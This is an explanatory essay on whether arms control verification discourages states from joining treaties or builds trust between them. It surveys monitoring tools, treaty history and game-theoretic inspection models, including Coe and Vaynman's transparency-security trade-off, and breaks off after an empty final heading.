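# Does verification discourage states from joining arms control agreements, or does it build trust between them?

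## What verification is and what it is supposed to do

An arms control agreement limits the weapons that states may build, test, keep or deploy. Verification means gathering information about a party's conduct and judging whether that party is complying with the agreement. Some agreements provide for almost no verification, while others have stationed foreign inspectors at the gates of missile factories. Scholars and diplomats have disagreed since the 1940s about the effects of verification. It may keep states out of agreements they would otherwise have joined. It may also make agreements between rivals possible, either because it detects cheating or because each side gradually learns from it that the other intends to comply.

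Inspectors inevitably see more than they are sent to check. Someone who walks through a military base to confirm that it holds no forbidden missiles also learns how the base is laid out, which would help in an attack on it. President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 carried the same risk. He offered to let Soviet aircraft photograph the United States freely if American aircraft could do the same over the Soviet Union, so that neither side need fear a surprise attack. The Soviet Union refused. Thirty years later, *The politics of verification*, a chapter of the physicist Allan Krass's book on verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reviewed the evidence and found that the flights could have both reassured the United States and helped it plan an attack. Washington did fear a surprise attack, and the flights could have eased that fear. But the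 US Strategic Air Command also lacked accurate targets for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces, and the flights would have supplied them.

### The tools

Monitoring is the part of verification that involves gathering information, not judging it. Its forms differ mainly in how much they depend on cooperation from the state being monitored.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which it uses without the other side's cooperation. The standard example is a satellite that photographs missile silos. The US–Soviet agreements of the 1970s on long-range nuclear weapons, known as SALT I and SALT II, relied on such satellites, and each party promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. The negotiators never defined the term precisely. Krass explains in SIPRI's *Technology and politics* that this vagueness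 spared them long bargaining and left room for new devices, but caused trouble whenever one side did not accept a particular method as legitimate.

Cooperative monitoring needs the watched state's help. In the simplest form, a state declares what it has. Under SALT II, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a common set of figures for their forces. A state can also give notice of what it is about to do, as European and North American governments promised in 1975 for manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. And it can make its weapons easier to see by satellite. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, recalls that the superpowers opened the roofs of missile silos as a satellite passed over, so that the other side could see that the declared missiles were still in place.

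On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a facility on a party's territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely inspects civilian nuclear plants and keeps tamper-proof cameras running there between visits. Its accounting and inspection of civilian nuclear material are called safeguards. A state can also volunteer for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that extends inspectors' access beyond the material the state has declared. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that one party demands because it suspects another. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 have the right to demand one.

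Diplomats usually call satellites "non-intrusive" and inspectors "intrusive". Krass distrusts both words. In the introduction to his book, SIPRI's *Verification*, he imagines a householder whose property strangers photograph from the air, whose telephone and post they monitor, and whose visitors they question on leaving. By the usual definition, none of this is intrusive because nobody has entered his home. States tolerate satellites largely because they are used to them and can do little about them. The difference between satellites and inspectors is therefore partly in how much they see and partly in what states have learned to tolerate.

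Verification is also hard to separate from spying in practice. Krass defines verification as the lawful part of intelligence work whose purpose is to show compliance, and espionage as the part that breaks accepted rules. But he thinks it is virtually impossible to design a monitoring device that collects only evidence of compliance. Specialists call anything else it collects "collateral information".

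Technicians must process the raw data from these tools, and specialists must analyse it, before anyone can say whether an event was a violation. Officials then make a political judgement about how much it matters. Uncertainty arises well before that stage. SALT II, for example, banned modifications that changed an existing missile's throw-weight (the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. Krass supposed that the techniques of the time might detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. More sensitive equipment is only a partial remedy, because it also produces more false alarms, in which innocent events look like violations.

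The table lists the main agreements, the year each was signed and its status in October 2026. Several of the most closely monitored have expired or been abandoned. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, according to SIPRI's latest account of nuclear arsenals. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts the INF, Open Skies and Conventional Forces in Europe treaties as abandoned, though Open Skies still binds the states that stayed in it.

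| Agreement | Signed | Main means of verification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | On-site inspection without restriction | In force |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | None specified; national technical means in practice | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | IAEA safeguards; wider access under an Additional Protocol | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | No inspections; consultation and complaint to the UN Security Council | In force |
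| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | National technical means | Lapsed (1977) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | National technical means | Lapsed (2002) |
| SALT II | 1979 | National technical means; agreed data | Never in force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | National technical means; data exchange; on-site inspection; permanent monitoring at a factory gate | Lapsed (2019) |
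| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | Data exchange; on-site and challenge inspection | Lapsed in practice (2023) |
| START I | 1991 | National technical means; data exchange; on-site inspection | Lapsed (2009) |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1992 | Observation flights | In force, without the United States and Russia |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Declarations; routine and challenge inspection | In force |
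| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Worldwide monitoring stations; on-site inspection once in force | Not in force |
| New START | 2010 | National technical means; data exchange; on-site inspection | Lapsed (2026) |

### Two purposes

Krass closes the SIPRI study with a list of propositions. The first, which has shaped much of the later discussion, is that verification has two purposes: to deter violations by a credible threat of discovery, and to build confidence in a treaty by demonstrating compliance.

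Deterrence does not require perfect detection. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, explains that a government considering cheating cannot know whether or how soon the other side will notice, and each additional source of information available to the other side makes this harder to predict. But a government that does not mind exposure, or expects no response to it, has little reason to refrain from cheating. Krass believes that verification deters large secret violations well but hardly deters small ones, such as a self-serving reading of an ambiguous clause. In his view, the only workable standard is whether the system can detect a militarily important violation in time for the other side to respond.

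The other purpose of verification is to give honest parties a regular, official way to show that they have kept the agreement. Although evidence can prove that a state has cheated, no amount of it can prove that a state has complied, since there may always be a violation where nobody looked. UNIDIR also warns that a state that is cheating may collect clean inspection reports and present them as proof of innocence.

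Verification's two purposes, detecting violations and reassuring the parties, can conflict. A system designed to catch everything also picks up many ambiguous events, and each one raises suspicion even when an innocent explanation is found. A system designed mainly to reassure encourages complacency and tempts the parties to test the limits. Krass's example is SALT. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent Soviet compliance, and he says the Reagan administration rejected that record on the same evidence. Krass wrote during the dispute and plainly sided with the treaties. At least one of the Reagan administration's charges was correct, since the Soviet government conceded in 1989 that its radar at Krasnoyarsk had breached the ABM Treaty. Still, his broader observation that political change can alter how people interpret the evidence holds.

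### Joining, complying and trusting

Much of the argument about verification confuses joining an agreement, complying with it and trusting the other side. A state joins by signing and ratifying the agreement, and complies by keeping to its terms. It trusts the other side if it believes that side prefers to keep the agreement as long as it is kept in return. A state can be confident that the other side has complied so far without trusting it, just as a guard can be sure that a prisoner is in his cell without trusting him.

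An experiment that Krass describes in the SIPRI chapter on politics shows that verification can accompany full compliance and still reduce trust. Student supervisors each had two workers, one they could watch closely and one who worked mostly out of sight. The experimenters arranged for both to produce the same amount, then asked the supervisors which worker needed closer watching in future. Nearly all the choices implied more trust in the unobserved worker, though the watched one had done nothing wrong. The supervisors could reason that the watched worker might have worked only because of the watching.

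One important difference between states and students is that the workers had no say in whether anyone watched them, whereas a government can refuse inspection. Krass himself regards a willingness to declare facilities and admit inspectors as an excellent sign that a state intends to comply. If so, accepting inspection can work as reassurance, an action by a state that raises others' trust in it, before any inspector arrives.

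A treaty can also have a good compliance record but fail to attract states it needs. UNIDIR holds that credible verification encourages most states to sign and discourages a small number, namely those that do not intend to honour the treaty and those that fear the intrusion. If only would-be cheats stay out, the treaty loses little and its compliance record will look better, but if honest states with something to protect stay out, the record may be just as spotless even though the treaty has failed at its main task. UNIDIR offers no count to support "a small number", and the size of that number is a large part of the dispute.

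### Four answers

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection keeps states out of arms control agreements. Monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also reveal information an enemy could exploit, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. Where this trade-off is severe, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, and they go on arming even though a limit would have left both better off.

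Others see inspection as a replacement for trust. If cheating is detected quickly and brings a response, the other side's private intentions no longer matter, and enemies can make agreements. American negotiators mostly reasoned this way during the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman accept this logic but argue that the monitoring required often reduces a state's security too much.

The Secretary-General took a more hopeful view in his foreword to an expert report for the United Nations (2007), writing that effective verification can build and strengthen trust among states. Krass, by contrast, argues that evidence of compliance produces confidence only between governments that are already somewhat willing to be convinced.

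The last group looks to domestic and diplomatic politics. Krass thinks that arguments about verification very often stand in for deeper disagreements about military doctrine or whether to have arms control at all. In a later book of her own, Vaynman links inspection terms to the uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest. In her account, states that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

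These positions mostly concern different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. A state may refuse an inspection for fear of exposure, even though the same inspection might have deterred it from cheating. The positions do conflict over why states decline to join. A government that turns inspectors away may be protecting secrets, or it may be using them as a respectable excuse to avoid a treaty it does not want. Coe and Vaynman answer the political account by arguing that domestic fights over arms control are bitter only because the trade-off rules out the monitoring that would satisfy each side's hawks. Their argument would be weaker if new leaders had accepted inspections while the secrets stayed much the same, and stronger if friendly governments had still failed to agree because inspectors would have seen too much.

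### The selection effect

Comparing treaties that have inspections with treaties that don't is a misleading way to judge whether verification discourages states from joining or builds trust, because states choose which agreements and inspections they accept. This distortion is called the selection effect, and a made-up case shows how large it can be.

States that accept inspections may comply more often than states that don't, even if inspections have no effect on behaviour. Suppose 100 states each sign one of two versions of a treaty, one with inspections and one without. Fifty are steady states, 90 per cent of which keep any treaty they sign, and fifty are doubtful states, half of which do. The steady states have little to hide, so 40 of them choose the inspected version, along with 10 of the doubtful ones. Of these 50 inspected states, 36 steady and 5 doubtful ones comply, or 82 per cent.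 Of the 50 uninspected states, 9 steady and 20 doubtful ones comply, or 58 per cent. The difference of 24 percentage points comes entirely from which states chose inspections.

Now suppose inspection raises compliance among the doubtful states it reaches from 50 to 70 per cent. The inspected group then has 43 compliant states instead of 41, or 86 per cent, and the gap between the groups widens to 28 percentage points. Inspection accounts for only 4 of those points. The comparison does not show its true effect on a doubtful state, which is 20 points, because 40 of the 50 doubtful states chose the version without inspection.

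The error can also make inspection look harmful. If governments insist on inspecting the states they suspect, the inspected group will contain 10 steady states and 40 doubtful ones. A useless inspection system will seem to cut compliance from 82 per cent to 58 per cent.

Studies of whether states join agreements face a similar problem. Coe and Vaynman report that the superpowers agreed to inspections in the rare situations where they judged the trade-off to be mild. If that is right, inspectors could learn little of military value under most of the inspected treaties, so the fact that those treaties ran smoothly is weak evidence about what inspectors would have exposed elsewhere. Cases in which a government refused inspections would show this better, but they are documented mainly in negotiating records, where governments had good reason to make their motives look better than they were.

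## Models of inspection as a deterrent to cheating and as a source of trust

An inspection game is a mathematical model with two players, an inspector with limited resources and a state that may gain by secretly breaking a rule. Modelers use game theory, a branch of mathematics, to work out each player's best choice given what the other is likely to do. They decide which states face inspection and how closely, so selection effects cannot distort the result, but they must also assume what the players want.

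In the simplest model, a state gains g if it cheats undetected, loses p if the inspector catches it, and gets zero if it complies. If the inspector catches a cheat with probability d, cheating brings (1 − d)g − dp on average. The state therefore has no reason to cheat once d reaches g/(g + p). With g = 3 and p = 9, that threshold is 25 per cent, so an inspector who would miss three cheats out of four can still deter. But the threshold depends heavily on p, the loss the state suffers from the other side's response. If p falls to 3, the inspector needs a 50 per cent chance of detection.

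O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, traces inspection models to the early 1960s, when talks on a complete nuclear test ban stalled because the United States demanded seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Several mathematicians then asked how an inspector could get the most deterrence from a fixed quota. Suppose that twelve suspicious tremors occur each year, that any one of them could be a secret test, and that a visit always reveals whether a tremor was a test. An inspector who picks three at random has a 25 per cent chance of visiting the right one, and one who picks seven has a 58 per cent chance. If, compared with not testing, a state would gain 3 units from an undetected test and lose 9 if caught, three visits are just enough to deter it. If it would lose only 3, the inspector needs six. Two governments that agree about the seismology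 could therefore still disagree about the quota if they differ on how much a violator would lose by being caught.

A quota also lets the inspected state count the visits, as *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) points out in describing the early models. Once the inspector has used them all, the state can test without risking an inspection for the rest of the year. The inspector therefore has to hold visits back. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives explicit formulas for the right probability of using a visit in a given period, which depends only on how many visits and periods remain.

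The same arithmetic applies to an inspectorate that watches many states. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, considered the minimum resources that an inspectorate such as the IAEA would need to deter every violation. If ten identical states each need a 25 per cent chance of a visit to be deterred, the inspectorate must make an average of two and a half visits per period. If it makes only two and spreads them evenly, each state faces a 20 per cent chance and none has enough reason to comply. Although no real agency could openly admit to leaving two states uninspected, the inspectorate would do better to divide its visits among the other eight, which would be enough to deter them.

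### Why harsher penalties may not reduce cheating

The discussion so far has ignored the cost of inspection. Suppose instead that each inspection costs the inspector 1, that catching a cheat is worth 10, and that an inspection always detects cheating. If the state always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting to save money, and the state would then start to cheat. If the state always cheated, the inspector would always inspect, and the state would do better to comply. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

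The inspector is indifferent between going and staying when the chance of cheating multiplied by 10 equals the cost of 1, so the state cheats 10 per cent of the time. The state is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of an inspection is 25 per cent, as before.

If the penalty doubles from 9 to 18, the state's threshold falls to 3/21, so the inspector needs to inspect only 14 per cent of the time. But the state still cheats 10 per cent of the time, because that figure depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. If the cost of an inspection falls by half, cheating falls to 5 per cent.

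Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derived several such paradoxes, including that the inspector uses verification technology less often as it improves. In the example above, if an inspection detects cheating only half the time, the state cheats 20 per cent of the time and the inspector inspects 50 per cent of the time. With perfect detection, these figures fall to 10 and 25 per cent. A fall in the number of inspections may therefore mean that verification has improved.

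The 10 per cent of cheating persists because the inspector decides each time whether a visit is worth the money. An inspector who could make a binding promise to visit slightly more than 25 per cent of the time would get full compliance. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, compared the two situations, allowing for imperfect detection. None of the three possible equilibria brings certain compliance when both sides choose at the same time, but the inspector can obtain it when they move in sequence. *Recursive Inspection Games* similarly shows that, under a quota, a committed inspector keeps the other side honest as long as any inspections remain.

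It is hard for a government to commit itself to inspecting. If the promise to inspect deters cheating, every inspection finds nothing, and the government is more tempted to skip the next one. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, raises the same objection about accusations: an observer who had announced a rule for accusing would sometimes have to accuse a state it believed innocent. He thinks modellers should not assume such a commitment unless they can identify something in politics that would enforce it. A treaty with a fixed schedule of routine visits probably helps enforce a commitment to inspect, since nobody has to justify each visit by suspicion, but it does not commit any government to act on what the inspectors find.

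### Evidence that comes in degrees

Real inspections produce false alarms, which weaken deterrence as well as causing quarrels. A state that expects accusations even when it complies has less to lose by cheating. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, includes this effect in the condition for deterrence. Suppose that, in the first example, the state loses 9 from any accusation, true or false. If the inspector wrongly accuses an honest state 10 per cent of the time, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 25 to 32.5 per cent. If false accusations occur half the time, it rises to 62.5 per cent.

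O'Neill complains that officials discussed verification as though a system either detected a violation or did not. In 1979 the US Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, described an official scale on which "high confidence" meant at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation. By that measure, an observer who alleged a violation on the slightest evidence would have a perfect system, and the treaty would collapse. O'Neill therefore describes a system by two probabilities, the chance of accusing a state that cheats and the chance of accusing an honest one. A better system lets the observer accuse cheats more often and honest states less often.

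Such a system can still leave the observer less certain. In O'Neill's example, the observer does not know how much the other state would gain by cheating, and each test signals either "guilty" or "innocent". He worked out how both sides would behave under an old test and an improved one.

| | Old test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "guilty" signal if the state cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a "guilty" signal if the state complies | 20% | 10% |
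| How often the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Observer's belief in cheating after "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
| Observer's belief in cheating after "innocent" | 50% | 3% |

The improved test cuts cheating by more than three-quarters. Yet after a "guilty" signal, the observer is less sure than before whether the state cheated, and in fact as unsure as possible. This is because the observer weighs the signal against the knowledge that few states would dare to cheat against such a good test. Reagan administration officials had promised to seek verification provisions that would limit ambiguity. O'Neill thinks they chose the wrong goal, because the ambiguity in his example arises from how well the system deters cheating.

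He also constructs a case in which a better test raises cheating slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The new test is especially good at clearing the innocent, so the observer becomes more cautious. False accusations fall from 24 to 10 per cent, while the chance of accusing a real cheat hardly changes. Both sides prefer the new test, although it would look like a failure if judged only by the number of violations.

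O'Neill also proves that, in his model, harsher penalties make cheating less likely when evidence varies continuously in strength, because the observer adjusts how much evidence to demand before accusing. The paradoxical claim that penalties have no effect on cheating therefore depends partly on assuming that an inspection gives a plain yes or no.

When one state accuses another of cheating, no court can reliably punish the violation, so the parties must enforce the treaty themselves. In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1990) treat maintaining treaties as tacit bargaining, in which states influence each other mainly by what they do. In an earlier article with Siverson, *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), they examined how imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation complicate attempts to slow an arms race.

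False alarms can end a treaty that both states are obeying. Suppose each state abandons the treaty at the first alarm, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm every year. The treaty then has only a 12 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If the states demand stronger evidence, and each one's yearly chance of a false alarm falls to 1 per cent, the treaty's chance of lasting ten years rises to 82 per cent, but cheating also becomes easier.

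### How inspections change beliefs

Models of compliance treat trust as a probability that changes with evidence according to Bayes' rule. To update the odds that another state is cheating, the observer multiplies them by the probability of the evidence if that state were cheating, divided by its probability if that state were honest.

Inspections that find nothing do little to reduce suspicion if they were unlikely to catch cheating. For example, an observer might think there is a 40 per cent chance that a state is cheating before five inspections find nothing. If each inspection had a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheating state, such a state would pass all five only 17 per cent of the time, and the observer's suspicion falls to about 10 per cent. If each had only a 5 per cent chance, a cheating state would pass all five 77 per cent of the time, and suspicion falls only to about 34 per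 cent.

This calculation assumes that each visit is an independent chance to detect cheating. If inspectors keep returning to the same buildings while the weapons are hidden elsewhere, five clean visits may provide no more evidence than one. Suspicion then falls only to 32 per cent, even at the higher detection rate.

False alarms can make an honest state worse off. Suppose other states begin with a 40 per cent suspicion that a state is cheating, and each inspection raises an alarm 30 per cent of the time if it is cheating and 10 per cent of the time if it is honest. Five clean inspections reduce suspicion to 16 per cent. Averaged over all possible results, five inspections reduce suspicion of an honest state to about 29 per cent. But an honest state has a 41 per cent chance of at least one alarm in five visits, which would leave it under more suspicion than before. One alarm and four clean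 reports raise suspicion slightly, to 42 per cent, and two alarms raise it to 74 per cent.

The observer's initial belief also matters. O'Neill points out that two rational analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If the evidence is four times as likely under cheating as under compliance, an analyst who initially put the probability of cheating at 10 per cent raises it to 31 per cent and still thinks the state is probably honest. One who began at 50 per cent moves to 80 per cent. Krass's view that evidence reassures only governments already somewhat willing to be convinced therefore doesn't require anyone to be stubborn, at least where the evidence is weak. Under Bayes' rule, enough good evidence would eventually bring the two analysts together.

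These figures measure confidence in compliance, not trust. Weissenberger, who worked at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, distinguishes compliers, which keep the treaty whatever the inspector does, from violators, which always break it, and deterrables, which would cheat if they could get away with it but comply under effective verification. Suppose an observer thinks a state has a 40 per cent chance of being a complier, 20 per cent of being a violator and 40 per cent of being a deterrable. Clean inspections gradually rule out the possibility that it is a violator. But as long as verification is effective, a deterrable behaves just like a complier, so no number of clean inspections can distinguish them. After five clean inspections, each with a 30 per cent chance of catching a violator, the probability that the state is a complier rises from 40 to 48 per cent, and further clean inspections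 cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

The better inspection deters cheating, the less we can learn from a state's clean record about what it would do without inspection. The supervisors in the experiment Krass described reached much the same conclusion about the worker they watched.

### What accepting inspection reveals

A government might learn more from the other side's decision to accept inspection than from the reports that follow. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the best-known theory of this kind of reassurance, in which a gesture raises trust only if an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating it. Accepting inspection is therefore informative only if a cheat would lose more by it than an honest state would.

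Suppose that any state gains 5 from joining a treaty. Under inspection, an honest state loses 2 through disruption and lost privacy, while a cheat loses 8 because it would have to give up its secret programme or risk exposure. The honest state joins and the cheat stays out, so an observer can tell them apart. If the inspections are so weak that the cheat loses only 3, both join, and the observer learns nothing from their joining. A state that merely wants to keep the option of cheating also loses something by accepting effective inspection, since it gives up that option. Whether states accept inspection can therefore distinguish some that have equally clean records.

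The theory works less well when an honest state has much to hide. Inspectors might see the weak points of its air defences, and the harm from admitting them might be 6. The state will then refuse an inspection worth 5, even though it doesn't want to cheat. If every honest state is in this position, all states refuse and the observer learns nothing from a refusal. If only half of them are, and the observer began with a 40 per cent suspicion of cheating, a refusal raises that suspicion to 57 per cent, so an honest state with secrets must either expose them or look guilty.

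If a skilled cheat can hide its programme well enough that inspection lowers its payoff by only 4, it will accept, while the honest state with secrets refuses. Acceptance then even becomes a reason for suspicion, unless enough other honest states also accept. So Kydd's condition may hold for one weapon and fail for another, depending on what else inspectors would see. A government's acceptance of inspection is good evidence of its intentions only when there is some reason to think that a cheat in its place would have refused.

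### Whether asking for inspection signals distrust

The opposite hypothesis is that close monitoring damages trust by showing the other side that it is under suspicion. Weissenberger's model gives this a possible basis, though he doesn't draw the conclusion himself. He shows that even free verification isn't always worth having, because false alarms can spoil a treaty with an honest partner. Suppose there are no violators, only compliers and deterrables. If verification raises false alarms 20 per cent of the time, and the observer loses half the value of the treaty each time, the average loss is a tenth of that value. Without verification, the observer loses the whole value if the partner is deterrable. Verification is therefore worthwhile only if the observer thinks the chance of a deterrable partner is more than 10 per cent. A partner who understood this could infer from a request for inspection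 that the observer put the chance above 10 per cent.

If the hypothesis is right, a challenge inspection should do more damage than a routine one, because routine visits that a treaty imposes equally on every member reveal nothing about what anyone thinks of the state being inspected. Reciprocal inspections should also give less offence. But the model cannot show that a state would become less trusting or less willing to comply after learning that another government doubts it. That depends on how people react to suspicion, which experimenters have tried to measure in the laboratory.

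Weissenberger himself tends toward the opposite view. He remarks in a footnote that verification requiring interaction and cooperation can help build mutual confidence, and that the need for verification seems to decline once that confidence is firm. This may be true, but his model doesn't show it, because it fixes the observer's beliefs about the partner at the start.

Models can support both sides of the argument about trust because each shows only that a conclusion is consistent with its assumptions. One worked case is enough to prove that a better test may leave more doubt, or that an honest state may lose trust under inspection. But models can't show how often either happens, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as the value a government places on a secret weapon. O'Neill says he did not build his model to produce numerical predictions. *Inspector Leadership*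 (2009), a chapter from a book of inspection models, even raises the question of whether its "optimal" strategies have much relevance to real conflicts.

The models of deterrence also have a more specific gap in how they treat the inspected state. O'Neill surveyed the formal studies of verification in 1991 and noted that few took that state's point of view. Weissenberger assumes that a treaty is already in force, and in his model, as in O'Neill's, a state that complies has nothing to fear from inspection except a false alarm. Under that assumption, better inspection can hardly give an honest state a reason to stay out of a treaty.

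## A model in which inspection exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman replace that assumption with the assumption that inspectors learn things that would help their own government in a conflict. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output. In principle, rivals could agree at once on whatever settlement an arms race would have led to, and keep the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states refuse the monitoring that would make a profitable deal possible.

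### The players and their choices

In the game, state B might arm, and state A wants to prevent this and might monitor B. In each period the two states divide a disputed benefit worth 1, such as territory or influence. A benefit that arrives one period later is worth δ times as much, where δ is less than 1, so a peace that lasts indefinitely is worth V = 1/(1 − δ) to the two states together.

At the start of each period, A either begins a conflict, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the benefit. B then chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, conflict also follows. If B accepts, it can secretly try to arm at a cost k. If the attempt succeeds, which happens with probability λ, A learns of it immediately, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. While B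 is closed, τ depends only on what A can find out through spies and satellites. If B opens up by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or making declarations, τ rises.

Coe and Vaynman use "conflict" for anything costly that A might do to preserve its power relative to B, including invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, support for a coup, and building more weapons of its own. B does best in a conflict if it has already armed. If it hasn't, B does at least as well closed as open, and A does at least as well when B is open as when B is closed. The transparency–security trade-off exists only because of this difference between open and closed. Inspectors may recruit informers or note targets, aerial photographs may show which units are weak, and an analyst may infer something B left out of even a truthful declaration.

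The model leaves out some complications of the inspection games. Monitoring costs nothing to carry out, and A never gets a false alarm, although Coe and Vaynman say a modest number of false alarms would not change their results much. Each side also knows what the other wants, so A doesn't have to wonder whether B is a complier or a deterrable. A knows that B will arm unless a deal makes arming unprofitable.

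### The three outcomes

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or fights. A might fight because an armed B would demand better terms and because B's spending on weapons wastes value that the two could have shared. B keeps inspectors out because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A expects anyway. A already knows why B refuses inspection, so it learns nothing from the refusal, unlike in the earlier signalling example, where a refusal raised suspicion.

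The second possibility is a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. A offers B more generous terms in return for not arming, and withdraws them if it catches B cheating. Let a and b be what A and B would each get if the deal broke down, and n what B would get from conflict once armed. The surplus that a deal creates is S = V − a − b, and a closed deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(n − b) − k.

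The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the gain from arming multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. B loses the surplus if its attempt to arm succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. Monitoring good enough to satisfy this inequality meets what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

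If satellites and spies aren't good enough, the two sides can try an open deal, in which B accepts inspection. The same inequality must hold at the new, higher τ, but a and b may have changed, since A may now do better in a conflict and B worse. A further inequality must hold as well:

a + λn + (1 − λ)c − k/δ ≤ V.

Here a is what A could get from conflict while B is open, and c is what B could get without a deal while closed. The terms after a add up to what B could expect if it expelled the inspectors and began to arm. A deal must give A at least as much as it could gain by attacking or counter-arming with what its inspectors have learned, and B at least as much as it could gain by expelling them. If these two amounts add up to more than V, no division can satisfy both sides. This security requirement sets an upper limit on how revealing the monitoring can be.

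If the least monitoring that deters cheating is more than the most that is safe, there can be no deal of either kind.

When monitoring reveals nothing of military value, however, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, no matter how strongly B is tempted to cheat. Suppose that B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of the cheating as soon as it began, and its response would be no slower than it would have been without a treaty. The deal therefore leaves A's military position no worse and saves both sides the cost of arming. In this model, fear of cheating prevents agreement only when B also refuses to allow enough monitoring because it fears what A would do with the information.

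### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Coe and Vaynman. Let δ be 0.9, so that lasting peace is worth 10. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period. Conflict is worth 6 to A and 3 to B, rising to 7 for B once it has armed.

Without a deal, B can expect at least 4.14 from trying to arm until it succeeds, even if A offers it nothing in the meantime. A will not accept less than the 6 it could get from conflict. These minimums add up to 10.14, but B's attempts to arm are expected to leave only 9.64 to share, so there is a conflict. A gets 6, B gets 3, and the remaining 1 is wasted. A deal would save that 1, and A can offer B any part of it as a reward for compliance.

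B's temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3) − 0.1, or 0.62. The expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), where τ is A's chance of detecting a failed attempt in the period after B makes it. The two are equal when τ is about 0.61, so a deal without inspections requires τ to be at least that high. If A's satellites give it only a 30 per cent chance, such a deal is impossible.

Now suppose that B admits inspectors, and that any increase in detection they bring also shifts some of the value of conflict from B to A. The result depends on how large the shift is. In the table, a shift of 0.5 means that raising the chance of detection from 0 to 1 would move 0.5 of conflict value from B to A. Only the detection that inspectors add to the satellites' 0.30 causes a shift.

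| Conflict value shifted to A per unit of added detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 1.00 | Deal with inspections |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.92 | Deal with inspections |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Deal only just possible |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.46 | No deal |

Suppose inspections raise the chance of detection to 0.8. If the shift is 0.5, A could now get 6.25 from conflict, so a deal must leave A at least that much and can give B at most 3.75. B would get 3.69 by expelling the inspectors and arming, or 3.65 by cheating while they were there, so it does better to comply with a deal that gives it 3.75. If the shift is 2, A could get 7 from conflict, so a deal can give B at most 3. B would not keep to that agreement, because it would still get 3.69 by expelling the inspectors and arming.

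The table also shows that exposure makes cheating harder to deter. The required detection rises from 0.61 to 0.92 as the shift grows, even though B's punishment for being caught gets worse. This is because A has a better alternative to the deal and so has less to offer B for complying.

The claim that a deal is always possible without a trade-off depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, so that B has little chance of arming before A can react. In the example, B has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, and even perfect detection would not deter B if being armed were worth more than about 8.6 to it. If the chance were 10 per cent, perfect detection would deter B even if being armed were worth the full 10. The result therefore holds when arming is very tempting, but not for weapons that a state can finish before others can respond.

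Reciprocal inspections, in which each side exposes itself equally, help less than one might hope. Coe and Vaynman consider this case in an online appendix, where both states can arm and inspect each other. Either state can expel the other's inspectors first and then exploit what its own inspectors have learned. The surplus must also outweigh both states' temptations to cheat, so a trade-off that is too severe for either one prevents a deal.

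### What makes the trade-off mild or severe

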